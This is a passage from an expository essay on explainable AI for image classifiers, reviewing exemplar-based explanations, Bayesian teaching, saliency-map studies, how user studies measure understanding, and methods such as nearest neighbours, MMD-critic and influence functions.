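Mann considers three reasons why nobody could make exemplars for a modern classifier, one of which is that the features it uses may be too alien. Researchers can make a classifier give a photograph an unrelated label by changing it too slightly for people to notice. She replies that some of these altered images also fool people who have little time to look. In a study by Zhou and Firestone, people correctly predicted how a model would label such images when they chose from a short list. Other researchers have found parts of networks that respond to snow, houses and ovens. If classifiers respond to features that people can recognise, pictures can show those features. If they don't, Mann thinks every other kind of explanation would probably fail too.

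Her evidence supports the modest claim that people can recognise some features, although picking the right label from a short list doesn't show that they knew which feature produced it. The last step of the reply seems too strong. An engineer could blur the finest detail in 1,000 photographs, find that many labels changed, and tell a colleague that the classifier depends on detail too fine to see. That explanation would be true and useful even without a picture of the feature. Mixed cases are more worrying, because if half of the score for "robin" came from the breast and half from invisible texture, a clear picture of the breast would look like the whole explanation.

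Features may also be too abstract to depict. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep networks learn to set aside differences in size, pose, position and rotation. A network may then represent a beak without representing its angle, but any drawing of a beak has to show it at some angle. Mann answers that a picture is a tool for understanding the network and doesn't have to be as abstract as what goes on inside it. A viewer can disregard the beak's angle just as she disregards other inert features. This reply works, because pupils can follow a proof about all triangles even though the triangle their teacher draws has particular angles. But the viewer can't tell from one picture whether the beak's angle matters, so whoever presents the picture has to make that clearer, for example by showing a row of pictures in which the beak stays and the angle varies. Mann accepts that large and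 mixed classes such as "animal" or "fruit" may be too varied for any small set of pictures to convey.

The remaining objection is that someone who makes an exemplar must already understand what it is supposed to explain. An ornithologist can point to the right features of a robin because she already knows them. Mann distinguishes passing on understanding from gaining it. Experts can generate pictures by a fixed procedure without knowing what will appear, and one group of researchers used such pictures to study each of the roughly 10,000 neurons in a network. Once the experts understand something, they can make clearer pictures of it for everyone else.

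The reply shows that a procedure can reveal a feature nobody knew about, just as litmus paper can reveal an acid to a chemist who didn't suspect one. But litmus is trustworthy because people tested it on liquids they already knew were acidic. A procedure for making pictures needs similar tests on models whose features the researchers know, perhaps because they planted a shortcut in the training data. Even then, the first person to see a new picture has only a hypothesis about what it exemplifies and must test it by changing some images.

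### How people learn a category from examples

Psychologists have long studied how people learn categories from examples. Prototype theories hold that people form a mental summary of a typical member and judge new things by their similarity to it. Exemplar theories hold that people remember individual cases and compare new things with those. (In psychology, an exemplar is any remembered case, and need not have the properties that Mann asks for.) Both kinds of theory can explain Eleanor Rosch's finding in the 1970s that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A robin is close to the average bird and resembles many of the birds that people remember.

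The theories make different predictions when a category has distinct subgroups. Adult robins have red breasts, but young ones are speckled brown. Someone who stored only an average would picture a bird with a half-red breast, which she has never seen, and might reject the young robin. Someone who remembered individual birds would recognise a young robin if she had seen one before. A single typical picture therefore suits a learner who forms summaries, but a learner who relies on remembered cases needs varied examples.

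On either theory, people rely on their own sense of similarity, so a birdwatcher may learn a category of birds from photographs that the classifier grouped by their backgrounds. If she assumes without evidence that the classifier groups the photographs as she does, psychologists would call this belief projection.

### One photograph of a hedge

An invented example shows how much the choice of photographs matters. Suppose a visitor thinks the classifier goes by either the red breast or the leafy background. She knows birds, so she gives "red breast" a probability of 0.9 and "leafy background" 0.1.

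She looks at photographs that have both a red breast and leaves, all labelled "robin". Both rules predict this label, say with a probability of 0.95. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, her new probability for the leaves is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.95} = 0.1$$

A thousand more photographs of the same kind would still not show her whether the model responds to the red breast. If they make her more confident that it does, she is mistaken about what they show.

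Then she sees a photograph of a leafy hedge without a red breast anywhere in it, and the classifier has labelled it "robin". Under the "red breast" rule this label had a probability of only 0.05. Under the "leafy background" rule it had a probability of 0.95. Her probability for the leaves becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.095}{0.140} \approx 0.68$$

A single photograph has reversed her opinion, and a second one like it would raise her probability for the leaves to about 0.98. If the classifier had given the hedge some other label, that probability would have dropped below 0.01.

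An example can help people decide between two rules only if the rules give different answers for it, so the usual advice to show typical cases has limits. A robin with a bright breast among bright leaves is typical of its class, but it doesn't show the visitor whether the model responds to the breast or the leaves. She needs a contrasting example that has one feature without the other, and the volunteer's table had none.

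Contrasts have limits too. Suppose the visitor had begun with a probability of only 0.001 that the classifier responds to leaves. One photograph of a hedge would raise it to about 0.02, and she would need three before she thought leaves more likely than not. If she had begun at zero, no number of hedge photographs would change her mind. And if the classifier responds to a watermark that appears on every photograph, including the hedge, she will wrongly become confident that it responds to leaves, because she never considered watermarks. It would be safer to show her pairs of photographs that differ in only one respect.

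People can also mistake a contrast, which shows how a model behaves, for evidence about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* describes two experiments with salary predictions. Some participants read how a prediction would have changed if one factor had been different. They then gave higher estimates of that factor's causal effect on real-world salaries than participants who saw only the prediction. The researchers found signs that designers could guard against this effect. The visitor who has seen the hedge would likewise need to hear that it is not evidence about where robins live.

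### Choosing examples for a learner

A good teacher would have shown the visitor the hedge first. Bayesian teaching is a method for making such choices by calculation. In the notation that Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, use, but with a sum over a finite number of possible sets, the probability that the teacher chooses a set of examples $D$ is

$$P_T(D \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid D)\,P_T(D)}{\sum_{D'} P_L(\Theta \mid D')\,P_T(D')}$$

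where $\Theta$ is the conclusion that the teacher wants the learner to reach, $P_L(\Theta \mid D)$ is the probability that the learner gives to it after seeing $D$, and $P_T(D)$ expresses any preference the teacher had in advance, for example for small sets. In the invented case, suppose the teacher wants the visitor to conclude that the classifier goes by the leaves. The teacher can show either another robin among leaves, after which her probability for the leaves will be 0.1, or the hedge, after which it will be 0.68. With no preference in advance, the formula gives the hedge a probability of about 0.87.

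The calculation depends on how accurate its model of the learner is. According to *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), every method of explaining AI has such a model, whether or not its designers state it. For instance, a program that shows the five nearest photographs seems to rely on the user noticing the same similarities that the network uses.

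*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 631 online participants. The researchers told them that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each participant saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels the robot, a ResNet-50 network, had given each one, without learning whether the guess was right. The robot had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 wrongly. Some participants saw only the photograph and the two labels. Others also saw four training images, two from each class, or saliency maps, or both. A computer model of the learner, also built on ResNet-50, rated sets of four images by the probability that they would lead it to the robot's label. For the sets the researchers called helpful, this probability was above 0.8.

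The group with helpful examples and maps did somewhat better overall than the group without any explanation:

| Correct predictions of the robot's label | Robot right | Robot wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows every right answer and projects it onto the robot | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| No explanation (76 participants) | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Helpful examples and maps (66 participants) | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

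Participants who saw no explanations mostly expected the robot to give the right answer. When they were familiar with the two classes, they were better at predicting its correct labels and worse at predicting its mistakes. Yang and colleagues conclude that people project their own beliefs onto the robot and that explanations weaken this habit. But the results would look much the same if people assumed that a trained robot is usually right, because they would still choose the label that seemed correct to them.

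The gain of 5 points also depends on how often the robot was wrong, which was on two thirds of the photographs. People who saw explanations were better at predicting its mistakes but worse at predicting its correct labels. If those rates held for a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time, people without explanations would score about 80 per cent and people with them about 75. The explanations would help only if the robot was right less than about 64 per cent of the time. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from a general suspicion of the robot rather than from knowing what it responds to.

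Comparisons across all the groups suggest that the maps caused most of this change. They improved predictions of the robot's mistakes but worsened predictions of its correct labels. Examples on their own made no significant difference compared with no examples. Helpful examples worked better than randomly chosen ones when the robot was right, but not reliably when it was wrong. Examples were most useful with unfamiliar classes. A person who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart can learn the difference from four good photographs, and can then predict the robot's answers when it labels the breeds correctly.

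That fits Mann's worry about real images, since the photographs seem to have taught people more about the classes than about the robot. It also fits how the researchers chose the photographs. They wanted to lead the learner to the robot's label for one photograph, but a learner can reach that label by the wrong rule. Teaching the rule itself would have been closer to the visitor's aim, and that calls for examples like the hedge.

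In another experiment, Yang and colleagues asked 74 people which of two pairs of images had influenced the robot's decision more. Participants chose the helpful pair over a random pair 53 per cent of the time, and over a deliberately misleading pair 64 per cent of the time. People therefore have some sense of which examples are helpful, but they would often accept unhelpful ones.

Folke and colleagues tried the method on X-rays with seven radiology residents and a medical student. The model was designed to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. For each X-ray, the participants saw four others: one in which the model had correctly found the condition, one in which it had correctly found none, and one mistake of each type. After also seeing a map of the new X-ray, they predicted the model's decision correctly in 6 cases out of 8 on average. The contribution of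 the examples is unclear because no group made predictions without explanations, and the map displayed the model's probability of pneumothorax at every pixel. Since the model based its decision on those probabilities, participants could have predicted many of its decisions by checking whether the map was bright.

### Reading a map through one's own explanation

The 2021 study used a neural network in place of a human learner, although it argued that people treat a robot much as they treat another person. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, modelled this habit mathematically. They propose that someone who sees a saliency map compares it with what she would have pointed to herself. If the map resembles the region she would have marked for "robin", she becomes more confident that the model's answer was "robin", but if it looks more like what she would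 have marked for another label, she thinks that label more likely.

They model this with Bayes' rule again. The starting probability of each label is the share of people who choose it without a map. The strength of the evidence is

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda\,(1 - s)}$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $c$ a label and $s$ the similarity between the map that the person sees and the one she would have drawn for that label, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. (The $e$ on the left stands for the map, and the one on the right is the number 2.718.) The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the evidence weakens as the maps become less alike. The curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's willingness to extend what they know about one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. Some exemplar theories of categories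 use the same curve.

To test the theory, the researchers used 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly. One group of 41 people guessed the network's label without a map, and another 46 guessed with one. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people drew around the regions they thought mattered for each label. Without maps, people guessed that the network had chosen the correct label 73 per cent of the time. Maps improved predictions of the network's mistakes by about 14 percentage points and slightly worsened predictions of its correct labels. The theory's forecasts for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses, where 1 would mean that both ranked the photographs in the same order. A version without the drawings, which used only what people believed beforehand, made significantly larger errors.

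This is better evidence for projection than the 2021 results, because people's own drawings helped to predict how others would read a map. The researchers averaged the drawings and the guesses, so the evidence is more about groups than individuals. It is also about maps. Nobody in the study learned a rule from whole photographs, so the theory's application to sets of examples is still a conjecture.

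For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the network less well with the map than without it. The theory forecast both declines and improvements, so a designer could in principle use it to withhold misleading maps from users. At present, the designer would have to ask dozens of people to draw on every new photograph.

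## How can a study measure whether users understand a model?

Suppose the reserve has to choose between two displays for its visitors, one with five similar photographs and one with a saliency map. The managers could ask visitors which display they found clearer, or test what visitors can do after seeing each one. Researchers who publish new explanation methods often do neither. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers about explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned tests on people in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, included a study with human participants.

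The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of research. An earlier survey by Nauta and others, which Suh and colleagues cite, found tests with users in about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. But some existing tests are weak. Some papers had only two or three expert participants, and many asked people little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

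Researchers have better options than that question. The main measures correspond to different abilities that theories of understanding name:

| What users do | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Rate their satisfaction or understanding | How well they think they understand |
| Predict the model's output on new inputs | Whether they can predict, at least for inputs like those they have seen |
| Predict the output after a stated change to an input | Whether they can answer what-if questions |
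| Find a fault that the researchers planted | Whether they can assess and explain the model, and intervene if they also repair it |
| Make decisions with the model's help | Whether they can assess single outputs |

### Predicting the output

In tests of simulatability, such as those that Hase and Bansal (2020) report in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people predict a model's outputs. Researchers can easily score these predictions against the model's actual outputs, but people can easily pass the tests without knowing anything about the model.

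Suppose the reserve's classifier is right on 90 of 100 photographs, and an ornithologist has to predict its label for each one. She has never seen the classifier at work, so she names the bird in each photograph. She scores 90 per cent, and someone who understood the classifier perfectly could beat her by only 10 points. If the researchers instead choose 50 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and 50 that it labelled wrongly, she scores 50 per cent with the same method.

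She might also assume that the classifier makes mistakes without knowing which ones. Say there are only two labels, "robin" and "other", and the classifier is right on a fraction $a$ of the test photographs. If she expects it to be right on a fraction $q$ of them, picked at random, her expected score is

$$a\,q + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With $a = 0.9$, her score rises from 10 per cent if she always expects a mistake to 90 per cent if she never does, so it mostly reflects how much she trusts the classifier. With $a = 0.5$, her score is 50 per cent whatever she expects.

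A balanced set, in which half the outputs are wrong, doesn't reflect how often the classifier is wrong in normal use. If researchers report the scores for right and wrong outputs separately, readers can work out the expected overall score for a model that is right, say, 90 per cent of the time.

Hase and Bansal also explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. In some earlier studies, people saw explanations of the same inputs whose outputs they had to predict. LIME's display includes an estimate of the output, so people who saw it could often read off the answer. Hase and Bansal also required people to answer every question. If users can skip questions, a method such as Anchors, whose rules each cover only some inputs, will look better than it is.

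The participants were 32 students, who worked with either extracts from film reviews or records of people's incomes. In the basic version of the test, each student studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs. For each true label, the model was right half the time, so a student who always named the true label, or always gave the same answer, would predict half the outputs correctly.

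The students scored about 70 per cent on this test before they saw any explanations. Comparing their final scores with guessing would therefore have overstated the effect of the explanations by about 20 points. Hase and Bansal instead compare the two rounds, but they attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. By then the students had also seen the 16 inputs twice and tried the questions once. A separate group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much the repetition helped. The students also couldn't look back at the 16 inputs during the test, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

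### Changing the input

Researchers can test whether users understand a model by asking them to predict its output on altered inputs. In a test they call counterfactual simulation, Hase and Bansal showed students an input, its true label and the model's output, then asked what the model would output for an altered version. The output stayed the same for about half of the alterations, so always answering "no change" would have been right only about half the time. The students made these predictions once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original output.

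One film review in the test described a film as "bittersweet", and the model classed it as positive. Anchors gave that single word as the condition for the output. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model classed it as negative. The rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no information about reviews without the word. An explanation can therefore be accurate about when an output stays the same without helping people predict when it will change. Across various kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 answers about the altered review were correct.

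A program made these alterations, and some results, such as "vibrant with devoid events", are not English a reviewer would write. Random alterations can also fail to test what the researchers want to know, such as whether visitors know that the classifier relies on leaves.

### Finding a planted fault

Researchers can also build a fault into a model and see whether users find it. For example, they could train a version of the robin classifier with a small watermark on every photograph of a robin. They would first check that removing the watermark changes the classifier's labels, because the classifier may not have learned to use it. Then they would show users the explanations and ask what, if anything, is wrong. Some users should get a classifier without the fault, to show whether people report the watermark only when it affects the labels or report problems with any classifier.

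A user who identifies the watermark can explain the model's mistakes, and one who then chooses better training photographs can intervene. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues that measured intervention more directly. Seventy healthcare professionals used explanations to edit a model's training data and then retrained the model, and the researchers compared the new versions' accuracy. Accuracy is a practical measure of success, but a participant who tries enough edits may improve a model without learning why it was failing.

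### Deciding with the model's help

Most users want to make good decisions, not predict a model's answers, so a prediction test is a proxy task, a simpler substitute for the real one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, examined whether the substitute gives the same results. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's answers. In the other, 102 people gave their own answers, most of them with the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

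Participants in the two experiments preferred different explanations. Of those who predicted the AI's answers, 62 per cent preferred the version with similar meals. Of those who made their own decisions with explanations, 63 per cent preferred the version with ingredients. Predictions were right 64 per cent of the time with either version. But when the AI gave wrong advice, people making their own decisions were right 63 per cent of the time with similar meals and only 48 per cent with ingredients. Most of them therefore preferred the version that protected them less well against bad advice, a difference that the prediction scores did not show.

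Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can ignore it when they make their own decision. In a small follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while they made the decisions, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals. Thinking aloud, a common way of observing users, may have changed the result by making them look at the explanations more closely.

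The experiment is better evidence against ratings than against prediction tests in general. In the prediction task, participants were told the true fat content of each meal. Someone who always gave the true answer would have scored about 75 per cent, while the participants scored 64. A test with the controls that Hase and Bansal used might have agreed better with the real task.

The accuracy of people working with an AI needs to be compared with the accuracy of people alone and of the AI alone. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its advice and 74 per cent with advice and explanations, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying every answer the AI gave. Their scores when the advice was wrong are more informative, although someone who knows a lot about food can reject bad advice without understanding the AI. Following a model when it is right and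 overruling it when it is wrong is called appropriate reliance, and people can rely on a model appropriately without understanding it, or understand it without relying on it appropriately.

### Feeling that one understands

It is much easier to ask people whether they understand a model than to test them, but psychologists had reasons to distrust such answers long before AI studies asked for them. Rozenblit and Keil had people rate, on a scale of 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people's ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their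 knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

One possible cause is that people feel they know anything they could easily look up or ask an AI about, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests. Another is the wording of the question. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a visitor who says she understands how the classifier works may mean she knows how to upload a photograph.

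Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who used AI explanations. Their participants saw loan requests with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. The explanations came from SHAP and coloured each fact about the borrower red if it raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it. Participants rated their understanding on a 7-point scale at several stages. The study had 107 online participants and another 40 who worked with a researcher present:

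| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | Online | With a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but far less than their ratings of their own understanding suggested. Neither writing an explanation nor taking the test changed those ratings much. The ratings fell only when participants saw their results, and almost anyone would lower a rating after learning that they had got most of a test wrong. The results for participants who worked with a researcher were closer to those of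 the original experiments, because their ratings fell as soon as they had tried to explain the model. They also spent longer on the task, nearly 11 minutes compared with 7.

Everyone in Chromik and colleagues' study saw explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions. It shows only that they raised people's confidence and that much of this confidence was misplaced. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with anywhere from a 2.9-percentage-point drop in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise. Ratings and accuracy could still be modestly related, but these results don't justify choosing a display for the reserve because visitors like it. Ratings may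 still help to predict whether visitors will look at it.

### From seeing a display to understanding it

Researchers can't tell from a low test score what went wrong. A user who can't predict a classifier's output from a saliency map may have failed to see the faint colours, thought that blue meant "important", or read the map correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) separates these problems in a model of understanding called CUE. Its three steps are perceiving the parts of an explanation, comprehending what they represent and interpreting what they reveal about the AI. The explanation's legibility, readability and interpretability support these steps, respectively. Success also depends on the user's goals, experience with such displays and knowledge of the subject.

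To test CUE, researchers showed 455 online participants heatmaps in three colour schemes and asked them to judge whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. Participants were right 51.4 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, yet their average confidence was 73 per cent. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment were less confident than the others and found the task harder, but were about as accurate. A colour scheme designed for people with colour blindness did not remove these differences.

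The evidence for CUE is thin, although Labarta and colleagues regard the results as support for it. They measured perception by reported effort and comprehension by confidence, which is a poor guide to what people have understood. When nearly everyone is guessing, better colours are also unlikely to show an effect on accuracy. CUE is more useful as a plan for a study. Researchers could ask the visitor to point to the brightest region, say what the brightness means, and then predict the label of an altered photograph. Her first wrong answer would show them which part of the display to work on.

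### Language models in place of participants

Good tests with people are slow and expensive, which is one reason they are rare. Kenny and colleagues tried replacing the participants with multimodal language models, which can process text and images. They adapted five published studies for 14 such models and checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as the people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

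Kenny and colleagues argue that a model can rank two explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. This works if the model's errors on the two explanations differ by less than the gap between the human scores. But researchers who are testing a new display don't know how large that gap is until they have tested the display on people.

The correlation of 0.65 is also less impressive than it seems, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all possible orders of three conditions have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the correct order. By the stricter measure of getting the whole order right, the models succeeded in 18 of 42 attempts across those three studies, compared with about 7 expected from random ordering. The models' rankings therefore carry some information about how people respond, but they are far from reliable.

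Little of this information concerns the displays that the reserve is considering. Two of the five studies asked people how willing they would be to follow advice or watch a film, which doesn't test understanding. The language models received the importance of each feature as numbers in text, so they never had to read a saliency map. In a test on short biographies, they did so well without explanations that adding them could make little difference. People also skip explanations that take effort, and they project their own reasons onto a classifier. The study doesn't establish that language models do the same. Kenny and colleagues recommend using their method alongside tests with people. The reserve could use the method to discard the weakest of a dozen designs, but it would still need tests with visitors to choose between the last two.

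## What do users learn from a model's training examples?

One of the two displays the reserve is considering shows a visitor five photographs from the classifier's training data. What she can learn from them depends on how a program chose them. The program might choose photographs that the network treats as similar to her own, photographs that are typical of robins, or the photographs that did most to make the network print "robin". These methods can produce completely different sets of photographs, and each supports a different conclusion.

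### Photographs that the network treats as alike

The network turns every photograph $x$ into a list of features, $\phi(x)$, before it computes any scores. A program can measure how far apart two photographs are in this internal space,

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\phi(x)_j - \phi(x')_j\right)^2}$$

and show the user the training photographs at the smallest distance from hers, which are called its nearest neighbours. The classifier's scores depend only on these features, so two photographs with almost the same features get almost the same scores. The display therefore shows something true of the model, namely that it treats these photographs alike.

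However, the distance counts every feature equally, while the classifier gives them different weights. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) correct for this by multiplying each feature by its weight for the predicted class and finding training images with similar products.

The correction can change which photographs appear. Suppose a classifier has only two features, one for a red breast with a weight of 0.1 and one for leaves with a weight of 2. A new photograph has the value 1 for both. One training photograph shows a red-breasted robin on a wall with a little ivy (1 and 0.2), and another shows a young brown robin among leaves (0 and 0.9). By plain distance, the robin on the wall is closer, at 0.8 compared with 1.0. With the weights included, the young robin is much closer, at 0.22 compared with 1.6. A visitor who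 sees several brown birds among leaves has a clue that the red breast hardly matters, but she has to notice the pattern herself because the features in a real classifier have no names.

Poché and colleagues also note that if the training data contain few photographs like the new one, even the nearest may be quite different from it. They add that the network may have given a neighbour a different label, which will confuse a user who expects the neighbours to support the answer. Some researchers deliberately show the closest training item with a different label, as a contrast. But good contrasts are rare in real data, since few collections contain the same robin in the same pose with and without leaves.

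Users could make their own contrasting examples by editing a model's input. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built an interface for electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It shows a recording's nearest neighbours next to an editor, where the user can change the recording and see how the output changes. The neighbours can suggest which features affect the output, and the user can test this with the editor.

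### A summary of the photographs

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes are rarely enough on their own, because people generalise too readily from typical images. Their method, MMD-critic, adds "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly.

The method picks prototypes that make up a small copy of the whole collection. To measure how good the copy is, it uses the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which Jitkrittum (2017), in slides about the method, writes as

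$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i, z_j)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are all the images, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the prototypes, and $k$ measures the similarity of two images, with 1 for identical images and values near 0 for very different ones. The first term is the average similarity between images in the collection, which stays the same whatever the program picks. The middle term makes the discrepancy smaller when the prototypes resemble the collection. The last term makes it larger when they resemble one another, so the program has a reason not to pick the same kind of picture every time.

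Suppose a collection has ten photographs of robins, with six among leaves, three on snow and one on a brick wall. For simplicity, similarity is 1 if two photographs have the same background and 0 if they don't. With a single prototype, the discrepancy is 0.26 if the robin is among leaves, 0.86 if it is on snow and 1.26 if it is on the wall, so the program picks a robin among leaves. Adding a prototype on snow lowers the discrepancy to 0.06, and adding another among leaves lowers it to about 0.02. The three prototypes now show leaves and snow in the same ratio as the collection, but none shows the wall.

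The program finds criticisms by calculating, for each image, its average similarity to the collection minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The result is 0.1 for the robin on the wall, −0.07 for those among leaves and −0.03 for those on snow. The program looks for results far from zero in either direction, so it shows the robin on the wall as the criticism. (In larger collections, an extra term keeps the criticisms from all being alike.)

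A visitor can learn from this display that robins in the collection mostly sit among leaves, sometimes on snow and rarely on brick. She learns nothing about the classifier, because it played no part in the calculation. The pictures would be the same for a classifier that used only the red breast as for one that used only the leaves. Kim and colleagues used a neural network to measure similarity in one of their tests, but it need not be the network that a user wants to understand. In their slides, they leave similarity measures that depend on the model to future work.

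People can easily mistake a fact about the training data for a fact about the model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies MMD-critic to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and finds many aeroplanes on white backgrounds among the criticisms. The survey concludes that most planes in the collection are in the sky, which is a fair description of the data. But a caption adds that the sky "is important for the plane", which a reader could take to mean that a classifier relies on the sky. Testing that would require changing the sky in the photographs and running a classifier on them.

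A summary of the data can still help someone investigate a model. Poché and colleagues suggest running the model on the prototypes and criticisms to look for weaknesses. If the classifier labelled the robin on the wall "sparrow", the warden would know of one failure and could look for the cause.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method on people, in a pilot study with four participants (three, according to their slides). For each question, participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose the group that a new picture belonged to. They were right 87.5 per cent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone, 55 per cent with randomly chosen pictures and 56 per cent with all the pictures. They answered fastest with prototypes alone, taking about a minute per question, compared with nearly two minutes with all the pictures.

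The difference between 87.5 and 75 per cent means little, because there were so few participants and their scores varied widely within each condition. The gap between selected and random pictures is larger and worth trying to replicate. Even if it held up, it would only be evidence about learning kinds of fox. The researchers define a method as interpretable if users can predict its results, but participants predicted which group an animal belonged to, not what a classifier would call it.

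### If one photograph had been missing

Influence functions take the training process into account. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's prediction would change if a particular training item had been missing. The obvious way to find out is to remove the item and train the model again, but doing this for every item would take far too long. They use an approximation from statistics instead:

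$$\mathcal{I} = -\,g_{\text{new}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{train}}$$

Each $g$ is the gradient of the loss on one labelled photograph. The loss measures how badly the model does on that photograph, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The parts of the formula are:

- $g_{\text{train}}$, the gradient for the training photograph, which gives the direction and strength with which that photograph pulls on the parameters. A photograph that the model already labels with confidence hardly pulls at all, while an odd or mislabelled one can pull hard.
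- $H$, the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average loss over all the training photographs curves as the parameters change. Its inverse makes the influence small where the other photographs hold the parameters firmly in place, and large where they don't.
- $g_{\text{new}}$, the gradient for the new photograph, which converts the change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the new photograph.

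Removing one of the $n$ training photographs changes the loss on the new photograph by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. If removing it would raise the loss, the training photograph was helping the model get the new one right.

In a very simple model, the approximation is close when one training example is removed but can be far off when many are. Suppose a model predicts a robin's weight by always giving the average of 1,000 recorded weights, which is 18 grams. That average is its only parameter, and with half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is 1. Removing the record of a 28-gram bird would lower the average by $10/999$ grams, and the formula estimates almost the same fall, $10/1000 = 0.01$ grams. Removing 500 records with an average of 20 grams would lower it by 2 grams, from 18 to 16, but adding up the separate estimates gives a fall of only 1 gram.

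The influence formula assumes a small change to the training data, so it can be badly wrong when a large group of examples is removed. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) add a correction and show that it improves the estimates for linear models, but Poché and colleagues report that the correction is probably impractical for deep networks. The sum of the separate estimates for each example may still be good enough to rank groups, since the order would be right even if every group's estimate were half the true size.

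Deep networks pose a more basic problem. The derivation assumes that training has found the single best setting of the parameters, with the loss rising in every direction away from it. Deep networks usually stop training before they reach such a point, and their loss has many local minima. Koh and Liang tested the approximation on a convolutional network that hadn't finished training. For the 100 most influential training images, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes from removing each image and continuing training. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, while even the smallest of the Vision Transformers mentioned earlier has 86 million.

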